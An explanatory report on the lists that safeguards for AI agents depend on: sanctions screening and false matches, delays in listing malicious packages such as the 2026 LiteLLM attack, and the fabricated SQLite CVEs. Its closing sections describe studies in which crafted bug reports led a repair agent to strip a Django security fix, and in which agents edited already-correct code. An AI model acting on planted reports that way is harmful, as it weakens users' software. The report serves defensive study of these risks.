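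OFAC declines to recommend a threshold and tells users to choose one based on their own assessment of risk. Most customers of one commercial screening service set it at 80%, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*. OpenSanctions uses 0.7 by default and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for users who want fewer false matches. These figures aren't directly comparable because each algorithm has its own scale. OpenSanctions also warns that scores may change significantly over time for users who always use its newest algorithm. A harness with a fixed threshold could then start missing people it used to catch, even though neither the list nor the payee has changed.

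Names in Arabic, Chinese and many Indian scripts produce more errors, and all these problems are worst when the program has only a name to check. An agent that reads a payee's name from an invoice will often have nothing else. It could ask the supplier for a company registration number before paying, which would help more than finely tuning the match threshold.

Regulators also look at the quality of matching. *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, a commentary on OFAC's guidance, notes that OFAC cited failures of approximate matching in a case against MoneyGram, a money-transfer company. In a case against the payment company Payoneer, OFAC treated "weak algorithms" as an aggravating factor.

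### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a payment service screens 1,000,000 payments, ten of which go to listed persons. If the screening catches 99% of true matches and wrongly flags 1% of the other payments, it will raise about ten true alerts and 10,000 false ones. About one alert in 1,000 is correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alert would need more than 800 hours to check them all. Reducing the false-match rate to 0.1% would still leave about 100 false alerts for every true one.

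Real systems seem to do somewhat better than this but have the same problem. SentiLink's *What do M. Alvarez, J. Kim, and F. Mohamed have in common* estimates that 98–99% of the alerts it sampled from older screening services were false. SentiLink sells to the same market, so it has reason to emphasise its rivals' errors, but OFAC also says that many potential matches are false.

A firm whose agent receives an alert has three imperfect options. The agent can refuse to pay, which in the example would leave about 1,000 honest payees unpaid for every listed one. It can wait for a person to review the match, which is slow and may cost more than the payment is worth. Or it can investigate the match itself by comparing birth dates, addresses and registration documents. A language model may be good at this, but the payee supplies much of the evidence and could hide instructions to the model in it.

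OFAC rewrote its advice on this step on 9 September 2026. It says a firm should compare everything in the entry with everything it knows about the payee, and may go ahead if it can "reasonably determine" that the match is not valid. The firm should keep records of how it decided. OFAC previously told firms to call its hotline if they found several similarities, but it now says it doesn't confirm matches, which leaves the decision to the firm. The new advice doesn't mention AI models, and it suggests escalating unclear cases to a supervisor or compliance department. OFAC writes in *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* that human intervention "becomes critical" when software flags an unrelated transaction.

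### Refusing a payment and freezing the money

If the match is valid and a customer has told a bank to wire money to the blocked person, the bank should freeze the money and report it within ten business days, according to OFAC. The money goes into a separate account that earns interest, and nobody can withdraw it without OFAC's authorisation. If the payment is illegal only because of the country or industry involved, and no blocked person has an interest in it, the bank must reject the payment instead, so the customer keeps the money.

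OFAC distinguishes an instruction to pay from an inquiry, so an agent that submits a payment just to see whether it will go through could get its owner's money frozen. Agents often learn by trying an action and reading the error message. This is harmless with most software, but it is a bad way to find out whether a payee is on the SDN list. The harness should look up the payee before it sends any payment instruction.

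### Companies and wallets that are not on the list

The 50 Percent Rule blocks some companies that are not on any sanctions list, and it applies through chains of ownership. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both companies are blocked, even though the person's indirect share of B is only a quarter. If the person owned only 49% of A, and no other blocked person had a stake in either company, the rule would block neither. An agent needs ownership records as well as the SDN list to apply the rule, and in some countries those records are private or unreliable.

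The rule is based only on ownership. EU and British sanctions can also apply to a company that a listed person controls without owning half of it, so paying the same supplier may be legal under one system and illegal under another.

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) makes the US rule less mechanical. It describes listed people who gave up property on paper but kept its benefits. One oligarch transferred his jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. A company sanctioned for drug trafficking reincorporated under a new name with new nominal owners. Warning signs include transfers to relatives, prices that make no commercial sense, and sales close to the date of the listing. OFAC treats none of these signs as decisive and tells firms to consider all the circumstances.

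The law firm Davis Polk thinks this guidance erodes the clear line that the 50 Percent Rule provided. OFAC replies in effect that the guidance is only explanatory, and aims it at cases where there is evidence that a blocked person once had an interest in the property. A lookup can't weigh such evidence, so a safeguard could at most flag a supplier with a complicated ownership history for somebody to examine.

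A similar ownership rule for exports is on hold. The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to certain foreign organisations. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but in November it suspended that change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an agent that arranges shipments should not automatically apply the 50% test to the Entity List, but its safeguard may need to do so afterwards.

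OFAC has included some cryptocurrency addresses in SDN entries since 2018, according to Cooley's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* (2021). Addresses can be matched exactly, so checking them avoids nearly all the false matches that names produce. But the owner can create a new address in seconds, and it won't be on any list. OFAC suggests using listed addresses to identify others that share a wallet with them. Analytics companies infer such links from transaction patterns and sell them. A safeguard that relies on these links catches more sanctioned addresses but also produces some false matches.

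### What agent payment systems screen

x402 is a protocol from Coinbase that lets an agent pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. Suppose the small firm's agent wants data from a paid service. The service's server replies with a price and an address, and the agent signs a payment. A company called a facilitator then checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain, and the server releases the data.

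Coinbase says its own facilitator screens every transaction and blocks payments to addresses that are under OFAC sanctions or in other high-risk categories. But CryptoSlate points out that x402 itself is neutral and that the hosted facilitators do the screening. According to Fireblocks' *x402 ecosystem*, any facilitator that follows the protocol can settle a payment from any client that also follows it.

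This arrangement protects the buyer poorly, because the seller normally sets up the facilitator on its own server. A sanctioned seller could choose one that doesn't screen, or verify payments itself. The buyer could still be liable, so its own wallet or harness should check the address before the agent signs. Coinbase's agent wallets screen transfers from the buyer's side, but an agent can also use x402 with other wallets.

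An agent can also pay for individual address checks through BlockSec's *x402 · pay-per-request compliance API*, with options from a simple label to a full report. As with packages, the harness should require the check instead of leaving it to the agent.

Human review is rarely practical at the scale of agent payments. Stablecoin Insider's *How to Choose an x402 Facilitator for USDC (2026)* cites Coinbase figures of more than 100 million transactions worth about $28 million, an average of about 28 cents each. Screening those payments by name, with a 1% false-match rate, would produce more than a million false alerts. Matching exact addresses makes such small payments feasible, but it still misses new addresses that haven't been listed.

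Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates to prove what a user authorised an agent to buy. This protects against an agent that exceeds its instructions, but a user can still unknowingly authorise a payment to a sanctioned company. When an agent pays by card, the bank that issued the card and the seller's payment processor, such as Stripe, have their own sanctions duties. Each knows its own customer, so an agent's card payment has more safeguards than a direct transfer between two wallets.

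### Who is responsible

US sanctions rules apply to individuals and organisations, and an agent is neither, so the firm that uses it is the obvious party to hold liable for an illegal payment. Szeftel (2026), in *Agentic payments compliance*, argues that payments between agents multiply a firm's sanctions duties "at machine speed" instead of removing them. Szeftel works for Range, which sells compliance services, but strict liability supports the argument because a firm can be liable even if nobody there saw the payment.

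The company that provides the wallet can be liable too. Capco's *OFAC Sanctions Guidance For Virtual Currency Companies* reports that BitGo, which offered wallets that left customers in control of their money, agreed to pay $98,830 over 183 apparent violations. That is about $540 each, far below the maximum. According to Capco, companies in OFAC's cryptocurrency cases commonly had information that would have revealed the problem but failed to use it. Agent harnesses often keep detailed logs of the pages an agent has read and the payees it has considered. If those logs showed that a supplier was in a sanctioned country, a firm would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known.

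### A false match at a car dealership

*TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, shows how loose matching can harm people who are not on any list. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, which included an alert that his name matched names on OFAC's list. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car instead. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, although a birth date could have ruled him out.

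Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then ruled, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages for the false alerts. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because nobody outside the company had seen the alert.

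Ramirez learned of the false match because the dealer told him. An agent that gets the same alert may buy from another supplier, and the rejected supplier may never find out that it lost a sale. It would then have no reason to ask for a correction. A harness could reduce this harm by recording each refusal and telling the payee which list caused it, unless the law forbids that.

### When governments disagree

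Sanctions lists can also conflict, because governments disagree about whom to sanction. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court over its investigations of Americans and Israelis. OFAC then listed the court's prosecutor and, later, several judges. OFAC's *Recent Actions* lists further designations related to the court on 18 August 2026, along with a general licence, which permits some dealings that the sanctions would otherwise prohibit. The EU supports the court and has not sanctioned its judges.

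The effects reach well beyond the US. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told the newspaper *Le Monde* in 2025 that American companies including Amazon and Airbnb had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. An American company that blocks him has made a correct match. A French hotel with no American connection would be free to accept him, but if its booking agent screened guests against the SDN list by default, the agent would turn him away anyway.

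Different countries' laws can require opposite actions. The US blocks most dealings with Cuba, while the EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba. Changing a threshold or improving the data cannot resolve such a conflict. A harness has to identify which country's law applies to the user and to each company that handles the payment, and refer the case to a lawyer when two laws conflict.

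### How a name comes off a list

A person on one of OFAC's lists can petition for removal by arguing that the original basis for the listing was insufficient or that circumstances have changed. Since 29 June 2026, petitioners have been able to apply through an online portal and request some of the information behind the decision, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. Someone who only shares a name with a listed person can't use this process, because they have no entry of their own to remove. OFAC suggests that they show the bank or other organisation an identity document and a screenshot of the list entry. If a bank has already frozen the money, the owner has to apply for a licence to release it.

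OFAC also removes entries on its own initiative. In one action, which the Treasury announced and Willkie (2026) reported in July, it took 84 people and entities off the SDN list. Some had died or ceased to exist, and others had been listed for over 20 years, sometimes with too little information for screening. OFAC also merged 18 sets of duplicates and added identifying details to 22 entries. Removing obsolete entries should reduce false matches with almost no loss of security, since a name with no birth date or nationality can match many innocent people.

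The UN's lists once offered much less recourse. In 2001 the Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets to comply. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze against him because the EU hadn't told him the evidence or given him a fair chance to contest it. The court held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they implement a UN decision. The EU listed him again with a short summary of reasons, and in 2013 the court ruled that the evidence didn't support those reasons.

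Partly in response to such cases, the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from its Al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole sanctions committee agrees to reject it or a member refers it to the Council. Kadi came off the UN list through this process in 2012. The Ombudsperson covers only the Al-Qaeda list, which now also includes the Islamic State. People on other UN lists have weaker procedures for seeking removal.

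It is sometimes unclear whether an entry concerns a person. In August 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash, software that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from, along with dozens of its addresses. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Some of the addresses belonged to programs on the blockchain that nobody could change or switch off. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that these programs were not property that OFAC could block under IEEPA, because no one could own or control them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the SDN list in March 2025. After that date, a wallet provider could still have refused a lawful payment if it used an older copy of the list or an aggregator that had not deleted the addresses.

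## The delay between a threat and its listing

Update latency, the time from the start of a threat to the moment a safeguard can see it in a list, has five parts:

| Part | What happens | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A user, researcher or scanner notices the threat | The malware hides well, or few people use the package |
| Verification | The maintainer checks the report | Reports queue up, or the staff are asleep |
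| Publication | The maintainer adds an entry or removes the item | Few people have permission to do it |
| Copying | Other lists import the entry | Imports run rarely or reject the entry's format |
| Refresh | The safeguard updates its own copy of the list | The safeguard rarely checks for updates |

An exposure is an agent action that uses the dangerous item before the safeguard can stop it. The number of exposures is the average rate of such actions multiplied by the total delay:

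exposures = actions per minute × minutes of (detection + verification + publication + copying + refresh)

Cutting ten minutes from any part of the delay prevents the same number of exposures, so it makes sense to start with the part that is easiest to shorten.

The delay often comes from how frequently a safeguard refreshes its copy of a list. If it downloads the list every hour, a new entry arrives after 30 minutes on average and an hour at most. With a daily download, the average is 12 hours. These delays add up when one list copies another, so an entry that passes through two hourly copies takes an hour on average. A safeguard that queries the maintainer's server directly avoids this delay unless it reuses old answers. Claude Code's web tool keeps each answer for five minutes, so it could miss a new entry for up to five minutes.

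### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers with stolen publishing credentials uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The malware collected passwords and access keys.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the malicious LiteLLM upload. PyPI took another 1 hour 12 minutes to quarantine the project, which stopped new installs. By then, the malicious versions had been downloaded more than 119,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes, or about 780 times a minute. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs at the time requested the newest version, while the rest specified an older, safe one.

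If PyPI had left the malware up and every installer had relied on a list refreshed hourly, the wait for the next refresh would have added about 23,500 downloads on average (30 × 783). In reality, many installers used no list, like the harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested. It is also unclear when the lists added an entry. *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) linked to entries in OSV and GitHub's database at 14:30 UTC the next day, so the entries appeared within about 28 hours of the upload and possibly much sooner.

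The number of downloads can exceed the number of compromised systems, because an automated build system may download the same package many times, and mirrors and security scanners download packages they never run. One of the two versions also activated its malware only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*.

FutureSearch, whose engineer reported the attack, gives a lower count of 46,996 downloads and says PyPI quarantined the versions after 46 minutes, at 11:25 UTC. But FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) shows the engineer downloading the malware from PyPI at 11:58, the time of the first report in PyPI's timeline. The lower count therefore probably covers only the first part of the attack.

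The engineer's computer had downloaded the malware six minutes after the upload of the second version. The code editor Cursor had started a tool server for its agent, and that server depended on LiteLLM. No realistic list would have included the malware in time. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until 11,000 processes froze the laptop. The engineer asked Claude Code to investigate. It first concluded that the processes were harmless, then identified the malware 27 minutes into the investigation. Without the bug, detection might have taken much longer.

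### How long malicious packages stay available

Other attacks in 2026 had similar timelines. PyPI's report also covers an attack on the package telnyx. StepSecurity (2026) reconstructed the March attack on Axios. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes a second attack on LiteLLM.

| Attack in 2026 | From upload to first report or notice | From upload to removal |
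|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM (March) | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |
| Axios (March) | A scanner had already flagged a malicious dependency | About 2 h 53 min |
| LiteLLM (October) | Just under 1 h 20 min | About 1 h 43 min |

In October, LiteLLM's staff took almost another hour to remove the malicious version from a second registry because they had to wake the people with access to it.

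In the Axios attack, removal took much longer than detection. The attackers first published a malicious package and then released versions of Axios that depended on it. A scanner from the security company Socket flagged the package within six minutes, according to Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* (2026). The first malicious version of Axios appeared about 15 minutes later, yet npm took nearly three hours to remove it.

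*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses advisories and postmortems to reconstruct 12 attacks on existing packages between 2018 and 2026. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Most of the packages were popular, which gave many users and scanners a chance to notice something wrong. Obscure malware can last much longer. *CHASE* (2026) cites a PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed up from March 2021 to November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads, or about 28 a day. The March attack on LiteLLM produced three times that total in one morning, so a short delay on a popular package can matter more than a very long one on an obscure package.

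A malicious package can remain available from mirrors after the original is removed. Bae and Yagemann studied malicious packages for the Go programming language that imitated legitimate ones in *Beyond Takedown* (2026). Of those that had disappeared from GitHub, at least 99.4% were still available through Go's public proxy, which keeps copies so that old programs can still be built. After they reported their findings, the Go team dealt with 1,377 versions. Python has the same problem. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages in PyPI's major mirrors. A list entry may be the only remaining protection for an agent that installs from a mirror.

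### Delays in other kinds of list

Accidental flaws take far longer than malware to reach a list. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable version of an npm package and the flaw's publication in OSV or the NVD. That figure isn't comparable to the three hours for malware, because a flaw usually does no harm until an attacker finds it. NIST's backlog adds to the delay for safeguards that match by product name.

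For the KEV catalog, the delay starts with the first attack on a flaw, which can come before the flaw has a CVE record. VulnCheck, a security company that keeps its own list of exploited flaws, reported that attackers had exploited 32% of the flaws it added in the first half of 2025 on or before the day their CVE records appeared. CISA can list a flaw quickly once it is public. It listed Log4Shell on 10 December 2021, about a day after disclosure, but the internet company Cloudflare later traced the first exploitation to 1 December.

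The best-known measurement of this delay for phishing is *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), in which Oest and colleagues recorded 4.8 million victims visiting phishing pages over a year. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect, so they were fully effective for only about the last five hours.

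Until 2024, Chrome's standard protection checked sites against a local list that Google updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google then switched to live queries because, it said, the average malicious site existed for less than ten minutes. A campaign can last much longer by moving between sites, but a safeguard that relies on an hourly copy would miss most such short-lived sites.

Sanctions lists have no detection delay, because the prohibition begins when OFAC lists someone. The delay comes from copying the list and refreshing the copies. In 2022 OFAC found that MidFirst Bank had kept accounts open for two people for 14 days after their listing and had processed 34 payments. The bank believed that its screening vendor checked all existing customers against new entries every day, but the vendor did so only once a month. This single case doesn't show how long vendors usually take. A firm whose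 agent makes payments could similarly misunderstand how often its wallet provider screens customers.

### Waiting before installing new versions

The main defense against slow listing is to wait before installing new versions. A package manager with a three-day waiting period ignores every version whose upload time in the registry is less than three days old. If the small firm's agent asks for a PDF package, it gets the newest version that is at least three days old, so an attack that ends within three days never reaches the firm.

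Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. These figures probably overstate how well waiting works against attacks in general, because the sample includes only attacks that somebody discovered and documented.

Most major package managers now offer a waiting period. PyPI's report and Willison (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, describe these settings:

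| Package manager | Setting | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm (JavaScript) | `minimumReleaseAge` | September 2025 |
| Yarn (JavaScript) | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | September 2025 |
| npm (JavaScript) | `min-release-age` | February 2026 |
| pip (Python) | `uploaded-prior-to` | January 2026 for fixed dates, April 2026 for periods such as "three days" |
| uv (Python) | `exclude-newer` | Before April 2026 |

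Since version 11, pnpm has by default waited one day before installing a newly published version, but it still installs a version published less than a day ago if no older one fits the request. If the user sets the waiting period explicitly, pnpm refuses to install versions that are too new, even when no older one fits. PyPI also publishes instructions for bypassing the wait in pip and uv by setting the period to zero, so the harness has to stop the agent from doing this.

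Dependabot's waiting period delays only Dependabot's own proposals to update a dependency, so it doesn't affect an agent that installs a package directly. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects with Dependabot had turned on the wait by the end of April 2026, about ten months after the feature's release. Most of those 135 chose seven days, and none had abandoned the wait entirely. GitHub later made a wait the default, which has probably changed these numbers a great deal.

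### What waiting costs

Waiting before adopting new versions can also delay security fixes. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, exempt security updates from the wait by default, but only if an advisory identifies the version as a fix. If the advisory is late or missing, the fix waits like any other version. PyPI advises developers to combine waiting with vulnerability scanning, but this works only if the vulnerability database is up to date and correct.

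Attackers may also be getting faster at exploiting flaws after a fix appears. LiteLLM (2026) warns that, with AI agents, a public patch can immediately show attackers how to attack. It plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing the patch and advisory. This gives organisations with private access time to upgrade, but deliberately delays the public listing that everyone else's safeguards need.

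Waiting works only if somebody finds the threat during the wait. An early user found the malware in LiteLLM because it froze a laptop. If everyone had waited a week, no user would have noticed it during that week. Scanners can replace early users to some extent, as Socket's did in the Axios attack, but attackers could write malware that stays inactive for longer than the usual wait. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* accepts short waits as a fallback but objects that they delay urgent fixes as well as malicious releases. Sonatype sells security tools that compete with simple waiting, but the objection is sound.

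pnpm also has an optional check that uses evidence of how a version was published. For example, the check blocks a version that someone uploaded by hand if earlier versions came with a signed record from the project's automatic build system. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, it flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day wait might have let through. But with the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the check by adding evidence of their own. The check also stopped pnpm from installing the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. In 14 of those cases, the cause was one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

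### Would faster publication help more?

If PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM immediately after the first report, it would have prevented about 57,000 of the 119,000 downloads (73 minutes × 783 downloads per minute). If a scanner had also caught the malware in six minutes, as Socket's did before the Axios attack, only about 4,700 downloads would have remained. Anyone who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided the malware entirely. For short attacks like this one, waiting protects the people who do it better than any plausible improvement in publication. Faster publication also protects people who don't wait, and it makes a short wait more reliable.

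Publishing automatic detectors' results without review would be faster, but detectors make mistakes. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) points out that malicious and harmless packages use the same system functions, so a detector has to work out what the code is for. In a 37-day test on PyPI, *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day, with two false positives a day. A person could review those in minutes, but without review, nearly half of the published entries would have been false. In another test, *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 PyPI packages, of which 31 were harmless, mostly demonstrations that users had uploaded as tests.

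A mistaken quarantine matters more for a popular package. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so a one-hour quarantine would block about 100,000 installs.

PyPI tries to balance speed and accuracy by giving extra weight to reports from trusted researchers. These reports can trigger a quarantine without PyPI staff having to act, which is how PyPI stopped the telnyx attack. But that quarantine came 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM, so automating the last step didn't guarantee a faster response.

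A harness could respond to an unreviewed warning by waiting instead of refusing the package. It could keep the agent on the previous version for a few hours while a reviewer checks the new one. A false warning would then delay the update by a few hours, which would do little harm unless the new version contained an urgent security fix.

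## False and planted entries

An entry that appears promptly can still be wrong. Some false entries are honest mistakes, and others result from poisoning, which means deliberately getting false entries added to a list or true ones removed.

### The invented SQLite flaws

SQLite is a small database engine built into many phones, browsers and other programs. In July 2026 a new GitHub account published 55 advisories, many about SQLite and the rest about other software, such as an image library and an audio decoder. MITRE assigned CVE identifiers to these flaws and began publishing the records on 27 July.

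One of them, CVE-2026-51302, described a "use-after-free" flaw in SQLite 3.41, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. A remote attacker could supposedly exploit it by sending a database command. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's copy, NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), includes a change log that readers can use to trace how the record spread.

| When (UTC) | What happened | Who could have caught it, and how |
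|---|---|---|
| 7 June to 27 July | MITRE reserved the identifier, then published the record | MITRE, by asking SQLite's developers |
| 27 July, 15:41 to 16:17 | The Dutch agency, Red Hat's bug tracker and the NVD copied the record | Probably nobody, because the copying was automatic |
| 28 July, 14:29 | A severity score of 9.8 out of 10 appeared | CISA, by running the demonstration in the advisory |
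| 29 July, 00:27 | A "Critical" rating and a score of 10.0 from Red Hat, a Linux company, reached the Dutch copy | Red Hat, by reading a ticket in its own bug tracker |

Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, wrote in a forum thread that MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers in the seven weeks between reserving the identifier and publishing the record (Hipp, 2026, *Fake CVEs against SQLite*). The Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other numbering authorities that handle other people's software rely on an "honor system". They often lack the money or access to verify reports themselves.

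The 9.8 score probably came from CISA, although the security company JFrog attributed the critical ratings to the NVD, with CISA agreeing. NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) showed no assessment by NIST on 27 July. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that the score appeared the next day, together with an assessment in the format CISA uses. That assessment correctly noted that a demonstration of the attack existed, but the demonstration didn't work.

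Red Hat could have caught the error most easily, because two similar records had already been rejected in its bug tracker. On 28 July, Nair (2026) opened *Bug 2507902* about one of them for Fedora, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors. Petr Khartskhaev, who was responsible for Fedora's SQLite package, closed the ticket in under five hours and called both records "completely bogus reports". About eleven hours later, Red Hat's rating of 10.0 for CVE-2026-51302 reached the Dutch copy, which went on to list 21 Red Hat products and components as affected. Red Hat had lowered its score to 7.6 by 30 July, when JFrog published its analysis. MITRE rejected the whole batch the next day.

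### JFrog's test of one record

*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how JFrog tested the SQLite records. The researchers downloaded the source code for each SQLite version named in the advisories, built it in an isolated environment, and ran the demonstrations with a tool that detects memory errors.

According to CVE-2026-51302, the function `exprComputeOperands` used memory after `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` had freed it. JFrog found that SQLite 3.41 did not contain `exprComputeOperands`, which the developers added in 2025. `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` did exist, but it only puts the number of a temporary storage slot back on a list for reuse and doesn't free memory. The demonstration ran without a crash.

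The other records that JFrog examined had similar problems. One cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines in that version. Khartskhaev found code at those line numbers in the latest version of SQLite, so whoever produced the advisory may have used newer code and given the wrong version number. Another record listed a fix in version 3.51.3, but the relevant file was identical in 3.51.2 and 3.51.3. In a broader audit of all 55 advisories, JFrog judged 54 to be fabricated. The remaining one described a real bug but had unverified details.

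JFrog thinks a language model wrote the advisories, partly because an AI-text detector flagged them. A detector's result is weak evidence on its own, and it would be a poor way to screen reports because people also use AI to describe real flaws. The account holder's motive is unknown. The SQLite project complains on its vulnerability page that hackers earn rewards based on the number and severity of the CVE records they write, which would be enough reason to invent some.

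Inventing flaws has also become much easier. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes how language models can rewrite old flaws as new ones and exaggerate minor ones, in text fluent enough to pass for expert work. Verification hasn't become easier in the same way because, as Berger points out in The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented*, someone still has to read the source, build the version and run the demonstration.

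### Getting the records removed

Hipp complained that MITRE accepts a record from anybody without validation, "but boy do they require validation to get one taken down!" He said MITRE had ignored SQLite's developers and acted only after others complained. More records from the batch appeared after the first public refutations. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-51294*, MITRE published that record on 30 July, the day after Hipp's warning.

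A project can gain control over its own entries by becoming a numbering authority, as some forum members suggested. Hipp looked at the procedure and declined, saying he already had enough process in his life. A small project may reasonably prefer to spend that time on its software, but it then depends on MITRE to check reports about it.

MITRE rejected the entry just under four days after publication, but some copies stayed uncorrected. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) last changed about 13 hours after the rejection, but three weeks later it still included the original description, a score of 7.5 and SQLite 3.41.0 as an affected version, and it had no withdrawal notice. OpenCVE marked the record as rejected, but in November it still displayed "10.0 Critical" next to that status. A safeguard that read only that score would have treated an invented flaw as critical.

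On its page for CVE-2026-51296, Red Hat now states that its products are unaffected and links to the SQLite developers' statement that the flaw is fictitious. This is more useful than deleting the entry, because someone who finds an old copy elsewhere can learn why it was wrong.

The false OSV entry probably would not have blocked many agents' package installs. It applied to SQLite's own source code, so a lookup for a Python or npm package would not match it. It also included no fixed version, and the hook that Bagmar and Saraf built ignores flaws without one. An agent that scans source code or a server for listed flaws would have been more exposed.

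### What an agent might do with an invented flaw

Berger warns that an agent might search for the missing function, write a patch for it, or recommend changes based on code that doesn't exist. JFrog did not describe any agent that had done so. An agent could also have upgraded SQLite, which would usually do little harm.

There is some evidence that a model can detect such fakes. SUSE, another Linux company, told Hipp that it had run many of the records through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. But SUSE presumably asked Claude whether the records were real, whereas a repair agent starts with an instruction to fix something.

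Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested agents in a similar situation. They gave the agents 200 bug reports about problems that developers had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Across five models, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The wording of the instructions made a large difference:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone |
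|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it or do nothing if there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling agents to reproduce the problem was therefore not enough without also telling them that doing nothing was acceptable. But the same instruction made agents more likely to ignore real bugs. When an earlier patch had failed to fix a problem, Sonnet left the code alone in 81.3% of cases, up from 70.7% when it had only the bug report.

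In a smaller test in *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models also changed correct code, each in most of its 50 runs. Neither test used database records, and an unnecessary edit doesn't always break a program. Newer models may also be better at leaving working code alone. Still, the results make JFrog's warning plausible.

Models may also fail to notice that a record's text is wrong. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) asked models about 500 CVE identifiers but supplied the text of a different record each time. The models often based their answers on the wrong text. A model's memory is thus a weak defence against a false record, and an agent needs to compare the record with the software itself.

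Deliberate deception can do more damage. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, wrote 51 false bug reports, some by hand and some with a small language model, and gave them to SWE-agent, an automatic repair system. SWE-agent produced the change the attacker wanted in 90% of cases. One report described a security fix in Django, a framework for building websites, as breaking legitimate pages. The agent removed the fix, and neither GitHub Copilot's code review nor the code scanner CodeQL flagged the change.

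The best filter for incoming reports stopped 47% of them, and checks on the finished patches were effective in 58% of cases, often with human help. The 90% figure includes reports that asked only for pointless work, such as adding a file with the digits of pi, so it is not a rate of new security holes. The experiment used bug reports, which anyone can post on a project's page. An agent might trust a CVE record more because it comes from an official database.

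### Other ways to poison a list

An attacker can also try to get an innocent server listed. In late October 2024, somebody faked the sender's address on connection attempts so that they appeared to come from servers of Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' locations. The attacker aimed the traffic at systems that report suspicious activity, sometimes automatically (Osservatorio Nessuno, 2024). Servers that seem to make many failed login attempts soon end up on blocklists.

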